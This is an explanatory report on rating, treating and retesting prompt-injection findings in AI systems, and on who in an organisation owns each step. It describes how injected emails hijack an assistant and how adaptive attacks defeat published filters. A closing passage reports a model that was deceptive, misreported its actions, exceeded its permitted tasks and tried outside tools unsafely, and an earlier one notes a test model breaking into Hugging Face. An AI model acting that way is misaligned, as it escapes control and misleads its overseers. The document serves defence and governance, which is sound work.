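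Jafarikhah and colleagues tested whether language models could do the scoring. They gave six models the written descriptions of more than 31,000 vulnerabilities from the public CVE list and asked for the eight Base metrics of CVSS version 3.1. They then compared the results with the ratings already on the list. They withheld the CVE identifiers to keep the models from recalling those ratings. GPT-5 did best overall. Its accuracy on six of the metrics appears below, beside the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer.

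| Metric | Most common answer | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 88.0% |
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 71.6% |
| User interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% |
| Scope (whether the harm spreads to other systems) | 67.8% | 76.7% |
| Harm to confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% |

The model was clearly useful for some metrics, but for attack complexity it hardly improved on answering "low" every time. The six models often made mistakes on the same vulnerabilities, so combining their answers helped only slightly. Jafarikhah and colleagues blame the descriptions, which are often ambiguous or leave out important facts. A better model can't recover facts missing from the description, which is another reason to write detailed findings. People assigned the published ratings that served as the correct answers, so some of the apparent errors may have been the raters'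 own.

Al Haddad and colleagues set a harder task, because SSVC includes the effect on the organisation. They tested four models on 384 vulnerabilities with twelve prompt styles and the three invented organisations, running each query three times, for a total of more than 165,000 queries. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the correct action about 22,200 times and gave about 11,900 false alarms. The other three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each gave more false alarms than correct answers.

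These were small or early models, and current ones would probably do better. But all four tended to exaggerate the risk, which still matters for automated ranking, because people have to sort the findings again by hand if a tool marks too many as urgent. The researchers also told the models what kind of organisation they were dealing with. A real company would have to supply and update that information itself.

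Both studies used CVE records, which mostly describe ordinary software, so the studies provide little evidence about whether two people, or two models, would agree on the factors in AIVSS. For example, an AIVSS assessor has to decide whether an agent's variation is "bounded" or "high". A team could test agreement by asking two assessors to rate the same twenty findings separately, then comparing their ratings before relying on either set.

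### Setting the order of work

A finding's place in the queue should depend on both its risk rating and the time needed to fix it, because the most serious risk may take the longest to reduce. Suppose half a day's work would remove the $6,000-a-year risk from the email reader, and another system at the same company carries a risk of $90,000 a year that would take 60 days to remove. The first job prevents $12,000 of yearly loss per day of work, and the second prevents $1,500. Doing the small job first is probably worthwhile, since it delays the large one by only half a day.

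A company that always ranked fixes by savings per day could postpone a dangerous but difficult problem forever, since there is usually another small job to do first. It therefore makes sense to start at once on anything that could ruin the company or hurt people, and to use savings per day only to order the rest. The system owner can estimate the days of work, but the risk owner should decide which losses the company can't tolerate.

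The order also needs revising when the system changes. OWASP calls for a new assessment whenever an agent gains a tool, a memory store or a connection to another system. If the first company lets its email assistant send messages and access payroll, the old finding could become a $600,000 risk, even though the tester's report hasn't changed.

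## How is a risk in an AI system treated, and how is the fix checked?

The email assistant that can send mail and reach payroll has an expected loss of about $600,000 a year, based on 200 malicious emails, a 6% success rate and a $50,000 loss for each success. The risk owner can reduce, avoid, share or accept this risk, and will usually combine these options. Somebody then has to check that the treatment works.

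### Four responses to the payroll risk

The company can reduce its expected loss by making attacks less likely to succeed or by reducing the cost of each successful attack. In this example, filtering incoming mail would cut the success rate to 1%. Removing the assistant's ability to send mail and access payroll would instead reduce the cost of each successful attack to $500 for cleanup.

| Measure | Successes per year | Cost of each | Expected loss per year |
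|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | $50,000 | $600,000 |
| Filter | 2 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| No sending or payroll access | 12 | $500 | $6,000 |
| Both | 2 | $500 | $1,000 |

Switching the assistant off would avoid the risk entirely, but users would lose everything it does for them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a task may not suit a language model if the system can't tolerate the risk that remains after other measures. In SQL injection, an older attack, text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model has no such separation, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

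Insurance would share the risk. A policy that repaid 80% of each theft would leave the company with $120,000 of the expected loss, but an insurer with the same estimates would have to charge at least $480,000 a year to break even. Insurance therefore makes more sense for a rare loss that could bankrupt the company than for twelve thefts a year. The OWASP AI Exchange, an open collection of advice on AI security, also counts outsourcing as a way to transfer risk, such as to a cloud provider with strong security. That might help against server break-ins, but the malicious email would work just as well on a hosted assistant.

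Accepting a risk makes sense when treating it would cost more than the harm prevented. Suppose the filter costs $20,000 a year. It would save $500,000 if it were the only fix, but it saves only $5,000 once the company has removed the permissions. A risk owner with the authority to accept the remaining $6,000 risk could reasonably do so and skip the filter.

### Six places to reduce the risk

The company can add a defence at several points between when an email arrives and when the assistant acts. The times below are rough estimates for a company that rents its language model.

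| Defence | Main cost | Time to deploy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Running costs and false alarms | Days | Attackers reword the email |
| Model training | Computing power and expertise, usually the supplier's | Months | New attacks differ from the training examples |
| Output filter | Useful links or text disappear | Hours for a simple rule | The harm comes from an action or a plausible lie |
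| Tool permissions | Lost features | Hours to remove access, months to redesign | Somebody overlooks a connection, or attackers misuse a permitted action |
| Human approval | Users' time | Days | People approve requests without reading them |
| Monitoring | Storage and staff time | Days | The alert comes after the money has gone |

False alarms can make an input filter disruptive. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on web pages with and without injected instructions. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall detection score of the 16 general models, but wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. If an email filter blocked genuine messages at that rate, an employee who received 50 a day would lose about seven of them.

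A small detector that the researchers trained flagged 1% to 7% of the harmless pages. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with roughly $19 to $181 for the frontier models. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which sells AI search. The researchers trained and tested the detector on pages from the same collection, so it would probably do less well on another company's mail.

A separate filter can help even if it uses the same model as the assistant. In tests by Chen and colleagues, models whose only task was to look for attacks flagged 74% of the injections that the same models obeyed as assistants.

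An output filter can be much simpler. A few lines of ordinary code can delete every link from a summary, however the attacker words the email. But the filter won't stop the assistant from giving false information or omitting an important message. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists defences that act before, inside and after the model. It warns that none is certain to work and recommends combining them and continually adjusting them.

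Restricting a model's permissions limits the damage when other defences fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between two developers that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose information it is processing, while it processes that information. Under this rule, an assistant couldn't access a company's payroll system while reading an email from a stranger who has no access to that system.

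Permissions can't stop an attacker from misusing an action the assistant needs. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's normal work, such as marking an important email as read, which an assistant that organises mail needs permission to do.

Human approval could cover some of these actions. For example, the user might have to confirm each outgoing message. But an attack can also make the assistant describe the message misleadingly, so the approval screen should take the recipient and text directly from the message. Monitoring may also give early warning, because attackers usually need several tries. As David C points out, failed attempts to use a tool can reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

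### Emergency, provisional and lasting measures

The Japan AI Safety Institute's three stages are a useful way to order these defences. As an emergency measure, the company can revoke the assistant's access to payroll and outgoing mail on the day it learns of the finding. Provisional measures might include the filter, alerts for failed tool use and required approval before any feature is restored.

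A lasting measure would change the design. One component could read outside mail without access to any tools, and another could handle payroll requests that come directly from employees. The supplier might also train the model to resist injections better, but the company can't control when that happens or how well it works.

The emergency measure in this example, blocking payroll access, is the most effective one and the one users will dislike most. Once the filter is running, a product manager may want to restore access, but that would raise the expected loss from $1,000 to $100,000 even with the filter in place. Removing an emergency measure should therefore require the risk owner's separate approval, based on the expected loss without it.

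The institute also recommends combining measures that prevent attacks, detect them and respond to them. For payroll, a one-day delay on changes to bank details would give staff time to reverse a fraudulent change. The delay would reduce the money lost in each successful attack, though attacks would succeed just as often.

### What happens when attackers adapt

The 1% attack success rate with the filter applies only to the attacks tested. A scammer whose emails stop working will try different ones, and defences often do much worse against attackers who adjust to them.

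In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had been introduced in papers reporting attack success rates near zero. They used automated search, other optimisation methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Four of the 12 defences were filters. Three of these let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

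Newer defences have shown the same weakness. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested defences for agents that use websites. Adaptive attacks raised success rates most where the original attacks had done poorly, so the defences that had looked best tended to lose the most effectiveness.

Chen and colleagues tested injections from real websites on seven agents. The original texts succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When an automated attacker revised each text after every failure, for up to 64 attempts, success rose to between 31% and 95%. The agents' answers were easier to change than their actions. Against Claude Sonnet 5, for example, attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks that required only a false answer and on 8% of those that required a change to files, messages or other data.

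A defence outside the model did better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's use of tools, and found that the adapted attack succeeded slightly less often than the standard one. However, the test used only one adaptive attack on one weak model, and the paper acknowledges that a poor attack could explain the result.

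The table shows results for five defences. The studies used different systems and attacks, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Defence | Source | Standard attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting: marks which text the model should trust | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign: trains the model on examples of attacks | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
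| ICD: gives the model examples of refusals | *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction: checks proposed actions against the user's task | *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Progent: restricts the use of tools | *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* | 4.2% | 2.6% |

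These figures don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could fail, but didn't measure how much work breaking it would take. Their automated attacks on filters also used the filter's confidence score after each attempt, and a scammer would rarely see that score. In the adapted rates from Chen and colleagues, a task counts as a success if any of up to 64 attempts worked, so these rates aren't comparable with the email assistant's 6% per email. But a scammer who finds a wording that works can send it to many people.

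Filters can still be worth having. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge, participants repeatedly adapted their attacks on an email assistant that could send mail. Detection filters stopped many attacks that would otherwise have made the assistant send the attacker's message. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports consistently low attack success against its own filter under an automated attack that learned from earlier results. This supports the filter, but less strongly than a test with skilled people would. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time.

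For the payroll assistant, the possibility of adaptation matters more than the filter's exact success rate. If attackers reached 30% per email despite the filter, the expected loss would be

200 × 0.30 × $50,000 = $3 million per year

Without payroll and sending access, the same 30% success rate would cost $30,000. Even if every malicious email worked, the loss would be 200 × $500, or $100,000, the same as the loss with the filter working as planned. These figures are only right if no successful attack costs more than $500. If an employee clicked a malicious link and gave away a payroll password, the loss could be much larger, so the company would still want to remove links from the summaries.

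### What to test after the fix

A retest should begin by repeating the original attack in the original configuration, using the records from the first test. If the attack email still works, the fix has failed, but even if it doesn't, the engineers may have blocked only its exact wording.

The tester therefore has to try variants: other wordings and languages, other places in the message, and attacks designed with knowledge of the fix. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence. Chen and colleagues found that detectors often caught different attacks when given the same injections as HTML, as simplified text and as a structured outline of the page, so a company whose assistant converts email to plain text should test the filter on plain text.

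Running some tests with the filter switched off also helps the tester tell whether the model itself has become more resistant or the filter alone is stopping the attack. If it is only the filter, the attack could work again as soon as somebody changes a filter setting.

Removing a permission is easier to check. The tester can bypass the model and try to send mail or open payroll with the assistant's account. Ordinary access controls return the same result every time, so one refused attempt per removed permission is much stronger evidence than one failed prompt injection. The tester should also look for other routes to the same function, such as a second account or a forgotten connection.

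Next, the tester checks whether the fix has broken anything that worked before. A filter that blocked every email would pass any attack test, so the tester also needs a set of genuine emails, including awkward ones such as a manager's legitimate instructions about payroll. Chen and colleagues pair every attacked page with a clean copy, and a company could do the same with its test emails.

Finally, the tester looks for new weaknesses that the fix has introduced, which Bullwinkel and colleagues warn can happen. If the company starts logging every email the assistant reads, the log becomes a new store of confidential information. If the filter moves suspicious emails to a folder nobody checks, a scammer might be able to get a genuine message moved there by replying to it with suspicious text.

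### How many clean attempts are enough?

Suppose the tester repeats the original attack 50 times after the fix and it never works. If the true success rate were still 2%, the chance of this result would be

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

A tester would therefore see a perfect result more than a third of the time even though one email in fifty still worked. To rule out a success rate p at 95% confidence, the number of attempts n, all of them failures, must be large enough that

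(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For p = 2%, n is 149.

The right number depends on the loss the company can tolerate. The last two columns below use the same 200 malicious emails a year.

| Success rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed | Yearly loss at that rate with payroll access | Yearly loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 49 | $600,000 | $6,000 |
| 2% | 149 | $200,000 | $2,000 |
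| 1% | 299 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $10,000 | $100 |

If the assistant can no longer reach payroll, 149 attempts without a success may be more than enough. If it still can, those attempts don't rule out an expected loss of just under $200,000. A company that wanted to keep payroll access and rule out an expected loss of $10,000 or more would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

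If one attempt succeeds, 149 attempts are no longer enough to rule out a 2% rate. A test that allows one success needs 236. The tester should choose the plan in advance, because adding attempts until the result looks good tends to make the system look safer than it is.

These calculations also assume that the attempts are independent and resemble future attacks. Repeating one email 149 times supports a conclusion about that email only. Testing 149 variants supports a broader conclusion, but the variants aren't a random sample of the emails scammers will write. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. A clean retest is therefore good evidence that the fix stops the attacks tested, but much weaker evidence that it will stop a determined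 attacker's next attempt.

### Who should retest, and when to close the finding

The engineers who made the fix should test it first, since they can correct obvious mistakes quickly. Someone else should do the retest that decides whether to close the finding. The original tester is a good choice, because she knows which variants nearly worked. If she designed the fix, a different tester should do the retest, in line with NIST's rule against assessing one's own work. An organisation that follows the Japanese guide and dissolves its red team after approving the improvement plan needs to reserve time and money for the retest beforehand.

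For a finding like the malicious email, reasonable conditions for closing it would be:

- The fix is running in the live system, with the same settings as in the retest.
- The original attack has failed as many times as the plan required.
- A tester who knew about the fix has tried variants, and the record gives their number and results.
- Genuine emails still get through at a rate the system owner accepts.
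- Any new weakness has its own finding.
- The person with authority over the risk has accepted what remains.

If the company accepts the risk without changing anything, the record should show "accepted" instead of "fixed", with a date for reconsidering the decision. Otherwise, someone may later assume the attack no longer works.

The company should also record which changes would reopen the finding, such as new tools for the assistant or a new version of its language model. It shouldn't rely on a retest of the previous version, because a newer model isn't always safer. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one-shot persuasion got around the safety training of Claude Fable 5 in 0.42% of attempts and that of Fable 5.1 in 7.63%. These were jailbreaks, so the figures don't show how either model would handle the malicious email.

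### The plan of action and milestones

Retests and redesigns can take months, and people may forget a finding in the meantime. NIST's catalogue of security controls therefore includes CA-5, which requires a "plan of action and milestones". According to Open Security Architecture's reproduction of the control, the plan documents how an organisation intends to correct weaknesses found in its assessments and to reduce or eliminate known vulnerabilities. The organisation updates the plan based on new assessments, independent audits or reviews, and continuous monitoring. US federal systems need the plan as part of their authorisation to operate, but NIST considers it useful for any organisation.

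A plan for the payroll finding might look like this (the details are invented).

| Milestone | Responsible | Due | Evidence of completion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke payroll and sending access | Platform team | June 1 | Refused test requests from the assistant's account | Done |
| Install the mail filter | Security team | June 12 | 149 clean replays, variant results and a count of false alarms | Retest in progress |
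| Separate the mail reader from all tools | Product team | September 30 | Design review and independent retest | Six weeks late |

The plan is a tracking record, so an entry marked "done" is only as reliable as the evidence recorded with it, and listing a risk doesn't mean anyone has accepted it. NIST lets each organisation choose how often to update the plan. Tarleton State University's *CA-5* sets the interval at two years, while FedRAMP's version, as reproduced in Cloudaware's *CA-5 Plan of Action and Milestones (L)(M)(H)*, requires updates at least monthly. Two years is too long for an AI assistant whose supplier may replace the model several times in that time.

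Regular updates also show what a delay costs. If the redesign is late but the assistant still has no payroll access, the expected loss stays at about $500 a month, or less with the filter. If a manager has restored access and is relying on the filter alone, each month of delay adds about $8,300 in expected loss, assuming attackers don't adapt.

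## How do testers, engineers and risk owners share the work of remediation?

The plan of action for the payroll finding names a team for each milestone, but it doesn't specify who must explain a missed date, who may decide the filter is good enough, or whom the engineers must consult before changing anything. Project managers often settle these questions with a responsibility matrix. For each task, it lists the people who do it, the one person who is accountable for it and the people to consult first.

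### A matrix for one finding

Suppose the company with the payroll connection rents its language model. A small model team chooses the version, writes the developer's instructions and adjusts the settings. Application engineers build the rest of the system and work for a product manager, who is the system owner. Security operations staff watch the logs and run the filters. The finance director is the risk owner, because stolen money would come out of her budget and she can pay to prevent the theft. Management means the executives above all of these people.

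| Task | Who does it | Who answers for it | Whom to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the finding | A tester repeats the attack while an application engineer watches | Head of testing | Model team, security operations |
| Rate the risk | Product manager, using the testers' success rate and the security logs | Finance director | Testers, security operations, legal and privacy staff |
| Choose a treatment | Product manager drafts options with their costs | Finance director | Testers, engineers, model team, security operations, legal and privacy staff |
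| Implement it | Application engineers remove permissions, security operations install the filter, model team changes settings | Product manager | Testers, finance director |
| Retest | A tester who didn't design the fix | Head of testing | Application engineers, security operations |
| Accept what remains | Finance director signs, or an executive if the risk exceeds her authority | Whoever signs | Testers, legal and privacy staff |
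| Inform users | Product manager sends the notice | Head of legal and privacy | Testers, security operations, finance director, management |

The finance director is responsible for the rating because she would bear the loss, which gives her a reason to question a figure that looks too low. A large company can give this job to specialists. *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (Ray, 2024) describes how Microsoft's AI red team sends each issue it finds to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which evaluates how much of a threat it might be before other groups deal with it. The measurement team neither found the problem nor has to fix it, so it has less reason to exaggerate or play down the threat.

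Three teams implement the fix, but only the product manager is accountable for it. She therefore needs to be able to get time from security operations and the model team, who may report to someone else. Otherwise she will be accountable for delays she can't prevent, so before the first urgent finding arrives, management should decide whether she can claim those teams' time.

The head of testing, who has no release deadline to meet, is responsible for the retest. The person responsible for the release date could be tempted to shorten it.

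Legal and privacy staff advise on both the treatment and the notice to users, because some treatments, such as logging every email, create legal problems of their own. If the logs show that a real attacker has used the weakness, data protection law may set a deadline for reporting the incident.

Employees need to know that the assistant can no longer send mail and that they shouldn't trust links in its old summaries, but they don't need the text of the malicious email. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants organisations to keep red-teaming reports under strict security because attackers could use them. The testers should therefore check the notice to employees before it goes out, in case it reveals more than its author realised.

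### When nobody answers for a task, or two people do

A task that nobody is responsible for tends to get lost at a handover. The engineers who install the filter may assume that the testers will check it, while the testers wait to be asked. The finding then stays open, or somebody closes it because the plan lists the filter as installed. If the same confusion delays the first fix while the assistant can still reach payroll, the expected loss of $600,000 a year comes to about $11,500 for each week of delay.

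Having two people answer for the same task can be just as bad. Suppose security operations and the product manager both answer for the mail filter. Security operations tighten it after a wave of scams. Employees then complain about missing invoices, so the product manager's engineers exempt all mail from known suppliers. Both changes are reasonable, but a scammer who takes over a supplier's mailbox can now get past the filter, and the retest results no longer apply to the live system. If one person had answered for the filter, she would have known about both changes and could have asked for another retest.

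Confusion over risk acceptance can do more harm. The finance director may approve the filter believing that the assistant has lost its payroll access, while the product manager restores that access because finance has approved the filter. The company then runs a hundred times the risk the finance director thinks she has accepted. A written acceptance should therefore describe the configuration it covers.

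A rating that is too low can also leave later tasks unassigned, since people rarely plan controls for a risk they think is small. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

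OpenAI then required a new form of monitoring when it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and needs roughly 20% more computing power. Testers can recommend a control like this, but only someone in charge of the computing budget can order it.

### Settling a dispute over severity

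Testers and engineers who argue about severity may be arguing about different things. If the engineers doubt that the attack works, both sides can watch it again. They may instead disagree about a definition, such as whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction in Microsoft's classification. Somebody then has to interpret the scale and record the answer so that they don't repeat the argument over the next finding. Security operations can often settle a dispute about the number of attacks by checking the logs. The finance director should decide how much loss the company will tolerate.

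Some disputes don't need settling straight away. Suppose the tester estimates the expected loss at $600,000 a year, while the product manager puts it at $100,000, arguing that existing defences would stop most of the emails. If the finance director will tolerate no more than $50,000, the company should remove the payroll access whoever is right. The difference would matter if her limit were $250,000, and it may matter later, when the company decides how much to spend on the redesign.

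When the difference does matter, the company needs a route for escalation with time limits. One possibility would be:

1. The tester and the product manager have two working days to agree on a rating or write down exactly where they differ.
2. The head of risk management, who doesn't run the product, sets the rating within two more days.
3. If either side still objects, an executive hears both and decides.

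While a rating is in dispute, the higher rating applies and any emergency measure stays in place. The tester must be able to escalate the dispute without the product manager's permission. In the interviews by Ren, Cheon and Li, managers sometimes stopped tests that had become inconvenient, and such managers would be unlikely to escalate a dispute themselves.

Using the higher rating during a dispute gives testers a reason to exaggerate. The head of risk management can discourage this by recording both the original and final ratings. If most of one tester's "critical" findings end up as "medium", the tester may need a clearer definition of "critical" or more information about the business.

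A tester who can't persuade the risk owner shouldn't be able to block the decision forever. The risk owner may accept a risk that the tester thinks is too high, but the tester's objection should be recorded beside the risk owner's signature. If the attack the tester warned about later happens, investigators can then see whether the risk owner knew about the objection when signing.

### How much risk may one person accept?

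Companies often limit how much a manager can spend without approval, and they can limit how much risk a manager can accept in the same way. For example, a product manager might be allowed to accept an expected loss of up to $10,000 a year and the finance director up to $250,000, while anything larger goes to the executives. These limits set the most each person is authorized to accept, so the finance director may well refuse a risk within her limit.

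The table compares the payroll assistant's expected losses with the losses if attackers adapt and succeed with 30% of their emails.

| Treatment | Expected loss per year | Who could accept it | Loss at a 30% success rate | Who could accept that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | Executives | $3 million | Executives |
| Filter only | $100,000 | Finance director | $3 million | Executives |
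| No sending or payroll access | $6,000 | Product manager | $30,000 | Finance director |

Relying on the filter alone seems to be within the finance director's authority only if attackers don't learn to get past it. Adapted attacks have defeated many filters, so the company would do better to choose who signs off based on the harm that could result if this one fails. That sends more decisions to senior executives, who may start signing without reading if they receive too many. A company could apply this rule only to systems that can move money, expose confidential data or hurt people.

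The limits should also apply to the total risk accepted for each system. Otherwise, a product manager with a limit of $10,000 could accept twelve findings of $9,000 each, or $108,000 in all, without telling anybody. She could do this without meaning to deceive anyone, just by handling findings as they arrive.

### The three lines model

Executives at a company with hundreds of AI systems can't check every matrix. Many large organisations, especially banks, use the three lines model to divide supervision. The Institute of Internal Auditors published a version in 2013 and revised it in 2020.

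The people who build and run the products form the first line, and they own the risks their work creates. Specialists in the second line oversee risk by setting the methods, advising the first line and challenging its ratings. Internal auditors, who are independent of management, form the third line and tell the board whether the first two lines are doing their jobs.

In the payroll example, the product manager, the engineers, the model team and the finance director belong to the first line. The head of risk management and the legal and privacy staff belong to the second. The security operations team is harder to place because it runs some controls and may also check other people's.

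Testers don't belong to a fixed line either. A tester on the product manager's staff is in the first line, while a central red team that reports to the head of security is more like the second. If auditors did all the testing, they would have to judge their own work when they audited the testing programme.

An internal auditor might pick twenty findings marked "closed" and ask for the retest results, the signed acceptances and proof that each fix is still running, but she wouldn't normally resend the malicious email herself. If six of the findings had no retest, she would have found a problem with the process that someone working on a single finding would probably miss.

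Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, suggests how AI developers could adopt the three lines of defense model. Research and product teams would form the first line, because their decisions about what to train and release create the risk. He argues that the model could reveal risks that no team covers, make existing risk management more effective and help the board oversee management. He doesn't compare the safety records of developers with and without the three lines.

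The model can make people less careful. An engineer who knows that two more groups will check her work may check it less carefully herself, and the second line may approve a rating because it expects the auditors to catch any mistake. The matrix helps a little because it names one person who answers for each task, even if others review it.

Small companies may also struggle to staff the second line. In his other paper, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), on the EU law that requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify, assess and respond to risks, Schuett expected few companies to have the expertise to create an AI risk management system internally. A small company could hire advisers to set up the method, but someone inside would still have to own the risk.

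### What the EU Code asks of model developers

The European Commission released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on July 10, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers may comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models or recall them were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

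The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with major cyberattacks. It applies to the providers of those models, not to AI systems built on them. The company with the email assistant therefore has no duties under this chapter, although its model supplier may.

Signatories commit to defining who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, and to giving those people adequate resources. The chapter distinguishes four responsibilities:

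- **Oversight** means supervising how the company manages systemic risk, typically through a committee of the board.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves, and belongs to executives who run activities such as research or product development.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping with that work and checking it. A signatory can meet this part of the Code by choosing an executive who doesn't also run the activities that create the risk.
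- **Assurance** means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the arrangements are adequate. Internal auditors can do this, with outside help where appropriate.

Ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance correspond closely to the three lines. The head of research owns the risks from the models her department trains, so she can't dismiss safety as another department's problem. She also has a strong interest in finishing the model, which is why it matters that a separate executive does the monitoring.

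Signatories must document these arrangements in a Safety and Security Framework. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, they commit to creating, implementing and updating this framework, which sets out the processes and measures that keep systemic risks acceptable. It includes the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

In a report on each model, the signatory also justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, gives the conditions under which this justification would fail and explains how it decided to proceed. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

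OpenAI (2026) published a document of this kind, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026, to explain how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI. The framework includes a section on deciding whether systemic risk is acceptable and another on allocating responsibility for risk management. OpenAI describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

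### Who decides whether OpenAI releases a model?

An AI developer that releases a model accepts the risk that remains after its safeguards are applied. The roles resemble those in the email assistant's matrix, but a mistake could do far more damage. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

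Evaluators first measure what a model can do and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the team responsible for this work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the research leaders for all three areas report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), so by that account one person is still responsible for the evaluations.

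OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the Capabilities Report and a second report on the safeguards. It assesses the residual risk and can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards or propose other conditions for release.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision, which explicitly includes "accepting any residual risks". The Japanese procedure does not include this explicitly. The same person is responsible for funding the safeguards, and so holds both powers of a risk owner. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

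| Job | Email assistant | OpenAI, under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Testers | Evaluation teams |
| Advise or challenge | Head of risk management, legal and privacy staff | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decide and accept | Finance director or executives | Chief executive or a person he designates |
| Oversee | Board | Board and its Safety and Security Committee |

The advisers have limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair for one-year terms and may decline to reappoint them. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". This is reasonable, because a committee with a veto could delay an urgent safety measure as easily as a release. But it leaves the board as the only formal obstacle inside the company to a chief executive who wants to release a model.

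Some of the checks are informal. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive information, and can raise concerns about violations. A chief executive who overruled the group would therefore have to expect some staff to find out.

The leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, after a recommendation from the advisory group. The person who accepts the risk can therefore change the criteria for accepting it. In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the highest level, "Critical". On August 18, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. By then, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company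 had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI revised its criteria after seeing an awkward result, which ISO/IEC 27005 is meant to prevent. That doesn't show that the company lowered its standards. It had paused work on Astra and added monitoring, and a framework written mostly in 2023 may well have needed stricter rules. An outsider would have to compare the old and new criteria to tell whether the standards had dropped.

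OpenAI says its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2 of that policy, from May 2025, Anthropic's staff wrote the reports, and internal and outside experts could comment. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to deploy the model. Before deploying it, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026, so the present roles may differ.

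Requiring two people to decide makes it harder for one of them to ignore bad news, but each may rely on the other to have read the evidence. Telling the board beforehand lets its members object while the model is still inside the company, when an objection is much more useful.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

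Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might have been unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, and it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when it met an obstacle.

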